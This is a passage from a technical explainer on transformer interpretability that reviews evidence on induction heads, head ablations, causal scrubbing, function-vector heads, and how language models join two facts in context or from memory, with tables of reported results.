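In this formula, $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on sample *z*, *f* measures how well the head performs induction, and $H^{-1}$ adjusts for the curvature of the loss. All of these involve only the head's weights. A sample gets a high score if training on it would push those weights towards better induction.

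They then retrained four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, over the stretch of training in which induction heads appear. When they removed the most influential samples (10 percent or less of the total), the heads formed later or more weakly. When they duplicated those samples, the heads formed sooner. In both cases, the gain from context changed along with the heads. Removing or duplicating randomly chosen samples had no such effect on the heads.

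The influential samples were mostly repetitive material such as XML, LaTeX, code and nonsense strings like "AczgAczgAczg". Chen and colleagues had a language model extract the patterns from these samples and write programs to generate similar text. Adding synthetic text based on the smallest model's samples raised the 160-million-parameter model's induction score from 0.508 to 0.558. Text based on the larger model's own samples raised it only to 0.521.

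Chen and colleagues call their result direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. That claim is too strong, because repetitive text could teach a model other ways of using context at the same time, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden common causes remain possible. The intervention also changed only how fast the heads developed. The heads eventually reached similar scores with or without the influential samples, and they continued to develop even when 95 percent of the samples in the window had no effect on the weights.

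### Removing heads from small models

Olsson and colleagues also ran more than 50,000 ablations, removing individual heads from models with up to six layers. In the models without feed-forward layers, almost all of the gain from context appeared to come from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

For most other heads, removing the head made the gain larger. This can happen because the gain is a difference between two losses, which can grow even when both losses rise. Suppose that a model's loss is 3.5 at the 50th token and 3.1 at the 500th, and that removing a head raises these to 3.9 and 3.4. The gain rises from 0.4 to 0.5, although the model now predicts both tokens worse. The model has lost some of its general knowledge of language, so context can improve its predictions more.

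"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" does not include ablations of its largest models. A bigger model has more heads to test, and each test takes more compute, so the total compute rises with the number of parameters to the power of 1.33. With a thousand times as many parameters, a full set of ablations takes about ten thousand times as much compute.

Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence. The first four rows of this table are about the claim that induction heads produce most of the gain from context, and the last row is about the weaker claim that they produce some of it.

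| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase change | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changed keys | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removal | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Not run |
| Best evidence for "most" | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |
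| Best evidence for "some" | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |

The paper's reputation rests on the right-hand column, where the evidence is thinnest.

### How much the textbook circuit explains

Removing a head shows that it matters but not how it works. A method called causal scrubbing tests an explanation of how it works by replacing every input that the explanation treats as irrelevant with the corresponding input from an unrelated text. If the explanation is right, the model should predict as well as before.

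Researchers applied this method to the induction heads of a two-layer, attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They tested it on text that ended in tokens after which induction tends to help. When they gave both induction heads another text altogether, the loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213, so the heads were worth 0.053. They scored each explanation by how much of this it recovered:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{0.213 - L}{0.053}$$

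where *L* is the loss after scrubbing. In the textbook account, the query comes from the current token alone, the key comes from the previous-token head, and the value comes from the attended token alone. The researchers tested each claim separately and then all three together, and extended the account until it worked:

| What the account includes | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
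| Textbook circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Plus the typical effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Plus the last three tokens in queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Plus a correction for first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The textbook circuit by itself reduced the loss only to about 0.194. It describes what the heads copy quite well, but it is much worse at describing the query, which is the final token's side of the match, because the heads respond to the tokens just before the current token as well as to the current token itself.

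This doesn't overturn the weight analysis by Elhage and colleagues, who had found the same basic parts. But if the simple explanation recovers about a third of the effect in a two-layer model without feed-forward layers, it may not explain most of what an induction head does in a 32-layer model.

### Removing heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova ran the removal experiments that Olsson and colleagues lacked, in Llama-3-8B and in InternLM2-20B, a larger open model with 2,304 heads. They measured few-shot accuracy instead of the gain from context. They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score and mean-ablated the top 1 or 3 percent (about 10 or 31 heads in Llama), using averages from running each model on 500 long samples of ordinary English. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers.

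The tasks included the word pairs with arbitrary labels described earlier, such as "grape shark: Foo". In three other tasks, the model had to distinguish random letters from letters that follow a pattern: repetition (X H X H), recursion (V D D D) or centre-embedding (X B V B X). The table shows the percentage-point fall in accuracy when they intervened on 3 percent of the heads. The prompts had ten solved examples, or twenty for the tasks with four labels.

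| Task | Llama: removed | Llama: pattern blocked | Llama: random | InternLM2: removed | InternLM2: pattern blocked | InternLM2: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 39.8 | 32.6 | 11.6 | 15.6 | 26.9 | 4.0 |
| Recursion | 38.6 | 32.6 | 6.9 | 21.0 | 31.4 | 3.4 |
| Centre-embedding | 29.7 | 28.1 | 8.9 | 15.1 | 21.0 | 4.6 |
| Word pairs 1, two labels | 30.0 | 17.2 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 12.3 | −0.7 |
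| Word pairs 2, two labels | 32.2 | 18.3 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 12.3 | 0.3 |
| Word pairs 1, four labels | 37.5 | 33.1 | 6.9 | 36.0 | 39.9 | 4.2 |
| Word pairs 2, four labels | 39.0 | 33.8 | 12.7 | 25.6 | 32.9 | 5.8 |

On the letter tasks, Llama's accuracy fell to between 51 and 53 percent, where guessing gives 50. Removing 1 percent of the heads cut its accuracy on repetition from 91.3 to 59.7 percent, while removing random heads left it at 85.9 percent. On the two-label word pairs, the same removal lowered accuracy by only 3 or 4 points with ten examples, but by 11 to 13 points with five. With more examples, the model seems to depend less on any one small group of heads.

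The "pattern blocked" columns show the results of attention knockouts. Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but stopped each token from attending to tokens that directly followed earlier tokens of its own category. A fruit, for example, could no longer attend to the animals that had followed earlier fruits. In Llama, this caused most of the performance loss that full removal did, except on the two-label word pairs, where it caused a little over half. Much of these heads' effect therefore depends on which tokens they attend to.

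In InternLM2, blocking the pattern did more damage than removing the heads. Crosbie and Shutova take this to mean that the heads depend on the pattern to work properly. One simple explanation is that the rescaling of attention weights makes a blocked head send information from the wrong tokens, whereas a removed head adds only its average output, which is harmless.

The knockout was also rather broad. Every label in these prompts follows a colon, so the final colon could no longer attend to any earlier label through the blocked heads. The result shows that the model needs these heads to look back at labels or at matching words, but it can't establish that they pick out the right label by fuzzy induction, because the same block would also have impaired a head that attended to all the labels equally.

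Results on ordinary language tasks were similar but less consistent. Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improve accuracy over none. For judging whether a sentence is subjective, removing 1 percent of Llama's heads cut this benefit by 63.8 percent when they were induction heads and by 11.8 percent when they were chosen at random. For the sentiment of film reviews, removing induction heads cut the benefit by 113 percent, so the model did worse with examples than without. On a hate speech dataset, removing induction heads had no more effect than removing random ones. Crosbie and Shutova did not try the knockout on these tasks, and they point out that no removal experiment could show that induction heads are the only mechanism.

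### Recalling a list in order

Induction heads should matter most when a model has to reproduce a sequence. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested this on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model a list of 500 common words in random order, followed by one word from the middle of the list, and averaged its predictions over 5,000 shuffles. Several models gave the highest probability to the word that had followed it in the list. People who recall word lists also favour the next word, but they favour other nearby words too, including earlier ones. The models showed almost no preference for those other nearby words.

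With a single head removed, the chat version of Mistral gave the next word a probability of about 4 percent. Removing 100 induction heads reduced this to 1.4 percent. Removing 100 other heads raised it to 6.9 percent, and most of the other models showed a similar rise. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some heads normally work against copying the next word. Copy suppression heads would do that, although nobody has checked whether removing them caused the rise.

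In a second experiment, the prompt contained lists of 14 letters, each followed by its repetition, and the model had to repeat the last list. The researchers measured how often the model followed one letter with the next letter of the list:

| Model | Nothing removed | 50 induction heads | 50 other heads | 100 induction heads | 100 other heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
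| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

With 50 heads removed, all four models do clearly worse without induction heads than without other heads, though the difference is small in base Llama. With 100 removed, about a tenth of Llama's total, three of the four models do badly whichever heads are missing, and the chat version of Qwen does worse without the other heads than without the induction heads. Removal experiments are most informative when the model still mostly works. The results also vary a lot from prompt to prompt, so the reversal in Qwen may mean little.

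Bajaj and colleagues used zero ablation here. On the word lists, they also tried a kind of mean ablation that makes the head attend equally to every position, which had a similar but smaller effect. The effects were also smaller when they removed induction heads from only the upper or only the lower half of the layers, so the heads that support ordered recall are spread throughout the model.

### Function-vector heads

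In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt found instead that few-shot performance depends mainly on function-vector heads, which carry information about the task the examples demonstrate.

The right continuation of the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, tall:" is "short", which no head can copy because it isn't in the prompt. The model has to infer from the examples that the task is to give opposites, then use what it learned about "tall" in training. A function-vector head helps carry the "give the opposite" task to the final token.

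To find these heads, researchers first record each head's average output on correct prompts for a task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples ("hot: small, big: cold, tall:"), so that the model can no longer tell what the task is. Finally, they insert the head's average output into the run with the shuffled prompt and see how much more likely the right answer becomes:

$$\text{FV}(h) = P(y \mid \text{shuffled},\ h \leftarrow \bar{h}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled})$$

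averaged over many prompts and tasks, where *y* is the right answer and $\bar{h}$ is the head's average output on correct prompts. This is a form of activation patching. The function-vector score measures the effect of what a head moves, while the prefix-matching score measures only where a head looks, so one head can score highly on both.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares induction heads with function-vector heads in three models of about 3 billion parameters. To separate the two groups, the researchers excluded the top 2 percent of each kind from the other group, then removed between 1 and 20 percent of all heads. In all three models, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance on 19 tasks more than removing induction heads did. Removing induction heads did more to reduce the gain between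 the 50th and 500th tokens.

So Olsson and colleagues can be right about the gain from context while Yin and Steinhardt are right about few-shot performance. It's harder to reconcile Yin and Steinhardt's result with that of Crosbie and Shutova, who also measured few-shot performance, but two differences help. In the tasks with labels like "Foo", copying is useful because the answer is always in the prompt and the model can't know it from training. And Crosbie and Shutova ranked heads by prefix matching alone, so if some of the heads they removed also carried information about the task, losing that information caused part of the damage.

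Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads behave like induction heads early in training, and Kapl and colleagues likewise saw function-vector heads emerge later than induction heads. Induction might therefore matter for few-shot learning as a stage in training, even where the finished model no longer relies on it, and removing heads from the finished model could not reveal this.

### The number of induction heads

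Kapl and colleagues compared a standard model with a grown model and a looped model. The grown model started with four layers, and the researchers repeatedly duplicated a block of layers in the middle, after which the copies trained separately. The looped model runs one block of layers twice. The grown and looped models both gained more from context than the standard model, and their performance fell more when the researchers removed a large share of their induction heads.

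In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended, through layer duplication, from two heads in the original four layers. The copies sit at the same position in layers that are multiples of four apart. Their attention maps would show similar diagonals, so a dozen bright diagonals in a model like this come mostly from copied heads rather than heads that each learned induction separately.

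More induction heads don't necessarily mean better copying either. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added a component at the output that can point to any earlier position and copy the token there. The model's prediction is a blend of the usual distribution and the copied one:

$$p(v) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda\, p_{\text{copy}}(v)$$

The model sets a new *λ* at each position, and $p_{\text{copy}}(v)$ is the total weight that the pointer puts on earlier occurrences of the token *v*. The pointer is much like an attention head, except that the tokens it points to go straight into the prediction. We could therefore read a map of its weights without separately checking what the pointer moves, but we would still need to know *λ*.

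They trained versions with 1.7 billion parameters and tested them on random tokens repeated once. In a test 128 tokens long, the new models had 4 heads with an induction score above 0.3, while ordinary models had 13 to 15. With full attention, the new model reproduced the second copy almost perfectly at every length. Its ordinary counterpart got worse as the sequences grew, and at 2,048 tokens its loss was 13.8 nats, higher than the 10.8 nats from guessing uniformly among all tokens. The pointer did the copying that ordinary models spread over many heads, so removing induction heads from such a model would show little about how it copies.

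### When other heads compensate

The pointer took over during training. Heads can also take over within a single run, as soon as a researcher removes another head, and this makes removals hard to interpret. Suppose that head A adds 3 to the logit for the right answer. Head B adds nothing while A is working, but adds 2 if A's contribution is missing:

| Heads in place | Amount added to the right answer's logit |
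|---|---|
| A and B | 3 |
| B only | 2 |
| A only | 3 |
| Neither | 0 |

Removing head A lowers the logit by only 1, although A had been supplying all 3 units, because head B then supplies 2. Removing B alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests one head at a time would call A minor and B irrelevant. If the researcher removes B after A, the logit falls by another 2, which makes B look twice as important as A even though B contributes nothing in the intact model.

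Real models behave like this for at least two reasons. Some heads become active when an earlier head stops, as Kamath and colleagues found in the Aunt Sally prompt. Others, such as the copy suppression head in GPT-2 Small, had been partly cancelling the removed head's effect. If a copying head adds 3 to a word's logit and a suppression head subtracts 1 in response, removing the copying head also ends the suppression, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 3.

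Removing a head can also lead researchers to credit the wrong head with copying the answer. If a researcher removes a previous-token head, the induction heads that rely on it can no longer find the token they should attend to, and the model stops copying. Performance drops even though the previous-token head never attended from the final token to the answer or copied the answer there.

One remedy is to remove heads in groups, as Crosbie and Shutova did, so that similar heads can't replace one another. This works only if the group includes the backup heads, some of which may have low prefix-matching scores. Another remedy is to remove one head while holding the others at their outputs from the normal run. This measures what the head contributed to the original answer, whereas ordinary removal measures how well the model performs without it.

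In the Russ prompt, the model might still answer "Showing" after a researcher blocks all attention from the final token to "Hay". The final token may never have used that attention. Or it may normally use it, and when that route was blocked, another head fetched the same information from "spouse", where an earlier layer had left a copy. To tell which explanation is right, the researcher would have to block both routes, or hold the other heads fixed while blocking the first.

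## Evidence from small models and question tests: joining two facts in one prompt

To find out where a model joins two facts, researchers have trained transformers small enough to trace in full, using prompts that contain only chains of facts. They have also asked large models two-hop questions about invented people. The small models show how the join can work. The question tests cover models that people use, but they measure only the answers.

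### Two ways to reach "Showing"

Without its ordinary words, the Russ prompt shrinks to five tokens:

Russ Hay Hay Showing Russ

The first pair gives the marriage, the next gives the birthplace, and the model must follow the final "Russ" with the city. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts in this format and describes two mechanisms that could answer them, each with three layers.

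Both mechanisms start like an ordinary induction circuit, with a previous-token head in the first layer. This head copies information from each token to the next position, so the first "Hay" position holds "Russ" as well as "Hay", and the "Showing" position holds "Hay" as well as "Showing".

In the sequential query, both hops happen at the final token. In the second layer, the final "Russ" matches the "Russ" recorded at the first "Hay" and copies "Hay" from there. In the third layer, the final position uses "Hay" as its query, matches the "Hay" recorded at "Showing", and copies "Showing" to the output.

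The double induction head joins the two facts at "Showing". In the second layer, that position uses its recorded "Hay" as a query, attends to the first "Hay" and copies the "Russ" recorded there. Both mentions of "Hay" match this query, so the head must attend more to the earlier one, or it will copy only half as much of "Russ". In the third layer, the final "Russ" matches the "Russ" now stored at "Showing" and copies the city.

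| | Sequential query | Double induction head |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | "Hay" records "Russ"; "Showing" records "Hay" | The same |
| Layer 2 | Final "Russ" attends to the first "Hay" and copies "Hay" | "Showing" attends to the first "Hay" and copies "Russ" |
| Layer 3 | Final "Russ" attends to "Showing", matching on "Hay" | Final "Russ" attends to "Showing", matching on "Russ" |
| Final token's bright cells in layers 2 and 3 | "Hay", then "Showing" | "Showing" only |

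In the third layer, the final token's row looks the same either way. With the double induction head, the model joins the facts one layer earlier, and this shows in the row for "Showing", under "Hay". A reader who checks only the final token would see it look back once, at the answer, and might conclude that the model never used the marriage.

Researchers could distinguish the mechanisms with attention knockouts. Blocking the final token's attention to "Hay" would disable the sequential query but not the double induction head. Blocking the second-layer attention from "Showing" to the first "Hay" would have the opposite effect.

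In a full-length prompt, the final token could also pick up "Hay" from the position of "spouse". The final token's attention rows would then have no bright cell under "Hay", even though the model made one hop after the other.

### When the birthplace comes first

"Showing" can collect "Russ" only if the marriage comes earlier in the prompt, and in the prompts of Guo and colleagues it always does. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, the first version of the study that supplied Russ and Hay, give an example prompt with the facts the other way round. Reduced to names, it is

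Hay Showing Russ Hay Russ

The sequential query works here unchanged, because the final token has access to every position. The double induction head described above fails, but a mirror image of it would work. In the second layer, the second "Hay" does ordinary induction, matching the "Hay" recorded at "Showing" and copying the city, "Showing". In the third layer, the final "Russ" matches the "Russ" recorded at the second "Hay" and copies "Showing" from there.

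The final token's map would then have a bright cell under "Hay" and none under "Showing", even though the head is fetching the city. So what a bright cell under "Hay" means depends on the order of the sentences. If the marriage comes first, the head can fetch at most the bridge entity from "Hay", but if the birthplace comes first, it may be fetching the answer itself.

### Longer chains of facts

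This mirror-image arrangement is the one that *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* analyses, for chains of any length. One hop is the standard induction task. Each further hop repeats the search from the position just found, moving only backwards:

$$\text{find}^1(i) = \max\{\,j \le i : x_{j-1} = x_i\,\}, \qquad \text{find}^k(i) = \text{find}^1\big(\text{find}^{k-1}(i)\big)$$

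In the sequence

b a e b c a b e b d e a

the final "a" last occurred just before a "b", so the one-hop answer is "b". The last "b" before that one came just before a "c", so the two-hop answer is "c".

The sequential query makes one hop per layer after the first, so it needs *k* + 1 layers for *k* hops. The paper proves that far fewer are enough:

$$L = \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

with one head per layer and vectors of a fixed size. The saving is possible because every position can search at the same time. After two layers, each position has found its own one-hop target. In the third layer, each position attends to its target and copies the target that position has found, which makes two hops. Another layer makes four, and so on.

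| Hops | Layers, one hop at a time | Layers, doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 16 | 17 | 6 |

For two hops, as in the Russ prompt, doubling saves no layers. For long chains, the paper shows that depth must grow at least in proportion to log *k* unless the model is very wide. This lower bound depends on an unproven conjecture from the theory of parallel computing that the number of rounds needed to tell one long cycle from two cycles of half the length grows with the logarithm of the length.

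Trained models followed the same pattern. The researchers trained transformers with two to six layers on sequences of 100 tokens from a four-letter alphabet, with 0 to 16 hops. Four layers were enough for up to 4 hops, five for up to 8 and six for up to 16, and the attention patterns closely matched the intermediate targets in the formula. In the last step of the six-layer construction, the final token looks back at a position that has already completed eight hops of its own, and an attention map would show this step as one bright cell.

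### A small model that learns to join facts

Guo and colleagues wanted to see which mechanism a model would learn when the prompt also contains irrelevant facts. They trained a transformer with three layers and one head per layer on prompts with five chains like Russ–Hay–Showing. The facts came in random order, but each chain's first fact always preceded its second. Each sequence had 23 tokens, including a start token, the question and the answer. The tokens stood for different entities in every prompt, so the model could not memorise answers.

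By about step 400 of training, the model had learned to answer with an end entity, the last item of a chain, but it chose almost evenly among the five. Soon after step 800, its accuracy jumped to nearly 100 percent. Skipping all the feed-forward layers made almost no difference at any stage, so the attention heads must produce this behavior.

In the guessing stage, the model already avoids the bridge entities, even though the final token attends equally to the closing tokens of all the facts in the third layer, and half of these are bridge entities. Guo and colleagues found that the second layer has by then given each closing token a record of every token that has opened a fact so far, and that the third layer counts these records negatively. A bridge entity also opens a fact, so it loses what it gained as a closing token, while an end entity keeps its gain because it never opens one.

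Take two chains, where Dan is married to Kim and Kim was born in Bristol:

Russ Hay Dan Kim Hay Showing Kim Bristol Russ

Suppose each closing token adds 1 to its own score and subtracts 1 from the score of every token that has opened a fact by then. These are simplified numbers:

| Attended token | Hay | Kim | Showing | Bristol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hay | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kim | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
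| Showing | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Bristol | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Total | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

The two cities tie, and "Russ" and "Dan" end up below zero. With only one chain in the prompt, this mechanism would always output "Showing" without using the marriage.

To check this account, Guo and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to an intermediate vector to see which tokens it would promote. At step 400, the vector that the third-layer head moves from an end entity gave that entity a logit of 7.14. It gave −1.55 to bridge entities that came earlier in the prompt and −0.02 to those that came later. The subtraction therefore depends on what came earlier in the prompt and isn't a fixed penalty on certain tokens. The main text describes the first layer as already copying the preceding token at this stage, but the appendix describes its attention at step 400 as uniform. This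 inconsistency matters little to the account because the guessing mechanism doesn't need that copy.

At step 10,000, the attention maps show the sequential query. Each closing token attends to its opening token in the first layer. The final token then attends to the correct bridge entity in the second layer and to the correct end entity in the third. Each layer has only one head, so no other head could be retrieving these entities. The researchers also confirmed with the logit lens that the vectors the heads move carry the identity of the attended token, so high attention in this model does show where the information comes from.

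Guo and colleagues call the double induction head more efficient in theory and describe its absence as a preference of the trained model. But for two hops, both mechanisms need three layers. The training objective may matter more. Their model had to predict only the answer at the end, whereas the models trained on the *k*-hop task had to give an answer at every position, which makes a separate search at each position useful. This explanation is only a guess, because the experiments also differ in the order of the facts.

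### Why the change is abrupt

To explain the sudden jump, Guo and colleagues reduced the sequential query to three numbers: *α* for the strength of the previous-token step, *β* for the first hop and *γ* for the second. The attention weights on the right tokens are then roughly

$$w_1 = S(\alpha, N), \qquad w_2 = S(\beta w_1, 2N), \qquad w_3 = S(\gamma w_1 w_2, 2N), \qquad S(u, M) = \frac{e^u}{e^u + M}$$

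where *S* is a softmax with one score of *u* and *M* scores of zero. The loss depends only on $w_3$, the weight on the answer.

Each hop's strength is multiplied by the success of the steps before it. With *N* = 23 and *β* = 5, the weight on "Hay" is 0.03 if the first layer is untrained (*α* = 0) and 0.76 if it works perfectly. So at the start of training, strengthening any one step hardly improves the answer. In simulation, the loss stayed flat for about 1,000 training steps, then fell sharply as all three numbers changed together.

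Guo and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the sequential query produces the abrupt change and that guessing produces the slow progress before it. The simulation supports the first claim, because nothing in the formulas obviously forces a sudden change. It adds less support for the second, because a model with no way to guess can't improve by guessing, so the missing slow phase follows almost directly from the simulation's design. The researchers also didn't remove either mechanism from the transformer itself.

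The three-layer model also has an easier task than a language model. In "Hay was born in Showing", the token before "Showing" is "in", so a previous-token head would not record "Hay" there. A large model needs another way to bind the name to the city. The small model's facts don't include relations such as "born in", either. If a prompt added that Hay works in Dover, a search for "Hay" alone would find two cities, and the model would need the word "born" to choose between them.

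### Llama2-7B and one distracting chain

Guo and colleagues then tested Llama2-7B on sentences built from six templates about families, places, languages, species and time zones. In one template, a species belongs to a genus, the genus belongs to a family, and the prompt ends just before the name of the species' family. The species and places had invented names, like the people in the Russ prompt.

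With a single chain in the prompt, the model usually predicted the right answer. Adding one distracting chain cut the probability of that answer by about half, whatever the template. With more chains, the right answer was hardly more likely than any one of the wrong end entities.

The researchers then trained the model further on 1,000 prompts, each with one distracting chain. Afterwards it gave the right answer a high probability even with five chains in the prompt. They had predicted this from the small model, because a sequential query works with any number of distractors.

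The researchers conclude that the original Llama2-7B guesses as the small model did at step 400, and that the extra training teaches it to solve the task properly. They infer this from behaviour, because they measured only output probabilities for Llama2-7B. All the attention maps in the paper, including those in its appendix, are of the three-layer model.

Plain induction could produce some of the same guessing. The species template ends with the word "family", and in each chain the same word comes just before the end entity. An induction head would attend to all of those end entities and promote them about equally, without the subtraction in the small model. The time-zone template allows a similar shortcut. The templates about mothers and fathers don't, because there the same wording comes before the bridge entities too, so induction is unlikely to explain all of the guessing.

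The success with five chains shows that the model now uses the name in the question to select a chain, but a double induction head would do the same, so this result doesn't identify the new mechanism either. Reversing the order of the facts would be a better test. With the birthplace first, a model that had learned the sequential query should still succeed, while one that had learned to collect "Russ" at "Showing" should fail. Guo and colleagues kept the order fixed throughout.

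With one distracting chain, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-7B behaved much like Llama2-7B. With more chains, Llama 3.1 and Qwen gave the right answer a higher probability than the distractors, but OLMo did not. Guo and colleagues suggest that the stronger models are close to the abrupt change they saw in the small model.

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-Based Language Models* examines the internals of language models on a related task, in which the model must infer a linking concept from the examples in its prompt. It reports that the model identifies the concept and then composes the steps one after another. This supports the existence of real intermediate steps, though both the sequential query and the double induction head have them.

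### Ten distracting couples

Balesni and colleagues compared facts in the prompt with facts learned in training. To test the learned facts, they made up 693 chains of a person, a spouse and a birthplace. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on all the individual facts and on two-hop questions about 450 of the chains. Then they asked two-hop questions about the other 243.

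When the two facts came from separate training documents, the models could recall each fact and could usually join them if they wrote out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, their accuracy was no better than chance. The two models whose loss the researchers could measure gave the right answers no higher probability than randomly shuffled answers. Writing out the reasoning helps because it splits the question into two steps that each need only one fact. Once the model has written "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in", the name "Hay" is in the text and the model only has to recall Hay's birthplace.

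The models did better when both facts were in the same training document. But Balesni and colleagues point out that a document that mentions Russ and then Showing can teach a model to associate the two directly, so it can answer the question without joining the facts. When each document also included facts about three other couples, accuracy fell but stayed above chance. With ten other couples, it fell to chance, although the models still gave the right answers a somewhat higher probability than random ones.

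For facts in the prompt, the paper tests Llama 3 8B without fine-tuning, using the prompts with ten extra couples and telling the model to answer without reasoning. The paper describes the resulting accuracy as "non-zero" and counts this as a success.

A model that picked one of the eleven cities at random would be right 9 percent of the time, so a score above zero is not enough to show that it joined the two facts. Chance also affects the comparison with separately learned facts. In that setting the prompt doesn't list the cities and chance accuracy is close to zero, so some of the difference between the two settings could come from better guessing when the cities are listed. A fairer measure would compare how often the model names the right city with how often it names each of the other ten. Guo and colleagues made that comparison and found that Llama2-7B was guessing.

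Balesni and colleagues suggest that facts in the prompt are easier to join because attention layers can "attend to both facts at once". They call this speculation, and they did not examine the model's attention. Taken literally, it can't be the whole explanation, because one lookup has to use the result of the other, whether at the final token or earlier in the text. With eleven birthplaces in the prompt, nothing marks Hay's as the relevant one until some position has connected Russ to Hay.

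### Facts held in the weights

Using the result of one lookup in another is harder for a model when the facts are in its weights than when they are in the prompt. Earlier research suggests that a model stores a fact mostly in the feed-forward parts of a few neighbouring layers. If the marriage is stored in layer 20 and the birthplace in layer 10, the model identifies Hay too late to look up where Hay was born. The tokens of a fact in the prompt have a residual stream in every layer, so a head in layer 25 can still attend to "Showing".

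Balesni and colleagues tested whether storage order was the problem. They trained layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B on the marriages and layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, which puts the facts in the right order. The model still failed to join them. Training it to represent the bridge entity partway through the network didn't help either. The researchers speculate that when a model learns the marriage, it learns "Hay" as an output, in a form that doesn't work as the input for looking up the birthplace.

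Balesni and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B could sometimes combine an invented fact they had taught it about a person, such as a favourite programming language, with something it already knew, such as who created the language. Without written reasoning, it answered about 20 percent of these questions correctly, well above chance. They can't explain why the model can do this with one invented fact but fails when both facts are invented.

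*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* measures how many facts models of different sizes can hold. Its results support the idea that a model must learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions without written reasoning, but only once if it can write the steps down. This would make sense if the model needs one copy of a fact in an early layer for the first hop and another in a later layer for the second, whereas a prompt has to state each fact only once.

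Newer models have become much better at joining facts from memory. Redwood Research tested several on questions about real facts that the models already knew, without written reasoning:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 on this test. But when the prompt gave the facts in tables and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly. Repetition may help because every position in the second copy of a prompt has access to all the facts in the first, so a model can join them at an earlier token whichever fact came first.

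## Evidence from swapped internal states: how large models bind and fetch facts

Asking a large model questions shows whether it can use the facts in a prompt. To learn how it uses them, researchers copy part of the model's internal state from a run on one prompt into a run on another and see how the answer changes. This method, called activation patching, has revealed several mechanisms that bring a fact from the prompt to the final token, most of which differ from plain induction.

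### Swapping one state between two prompts

Here are two prompts that ask the same question about different facts:

- Russ lives in Showing. Dan lives in Bristol. Dan's city:
- Dan lives in Dover. Russ lives in Leeds. Dan's city:

The model should complete the top prompt, the target, with "Bristol" and the bottom prompt, the source, with "Dover". A researcher runs the model on the source prompt and saves the vector at the final colon after, say, layer 40. The researcher then runs the target prompt and overwrites the colon's vector at that layer with the saved one:

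$$x_n^{40}(\text{target}) \leftarrow x_n^{40}(\text{source})$$

The remaining layers run as usual. Their heads can still attend to the words of the target prompt, but the internal state at the colon is now the one the model computed from the source prompt.

| Answer after the swap | What the saved vector probably carried |
|---|---|
| Bristol | Nothing that affects the answer, or only the name "Dan" |
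| Dover | The answer itself |
| Showing | A reference to the first city in the prompt |

"Showing" is the most informative result because it is the wrong answer to both prompts. The swap can't have copied the word from the source prompt, which doesn't contain it, and the target prompt alone produces "Bristol". The saved vector must have held something that picks out Dover in the source prompt and Showing in the target prompt.

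If researchers predict "Showing" in advance and the model outputs it after almost every swap, random guessing by a disrupted model is a poor explanation. A model that picked one of the two cities at random would output "Showing" only half the time. Two cities are too few to distinguish "the first city" from "the city that isn't second", so longer lists make better tests.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small

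Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used patching to study how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model scored the correct name above the other 99.3 percent of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80 percent. The two figures may measure different things, since a model can score "Mary" above "John" and still score a word like "the" highest.

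The final token, "to", also occurs earlier in "went to the store", so a plain induction head would attend to the "the" that follows the earlier "to" and promote "the" instead of "Mary".

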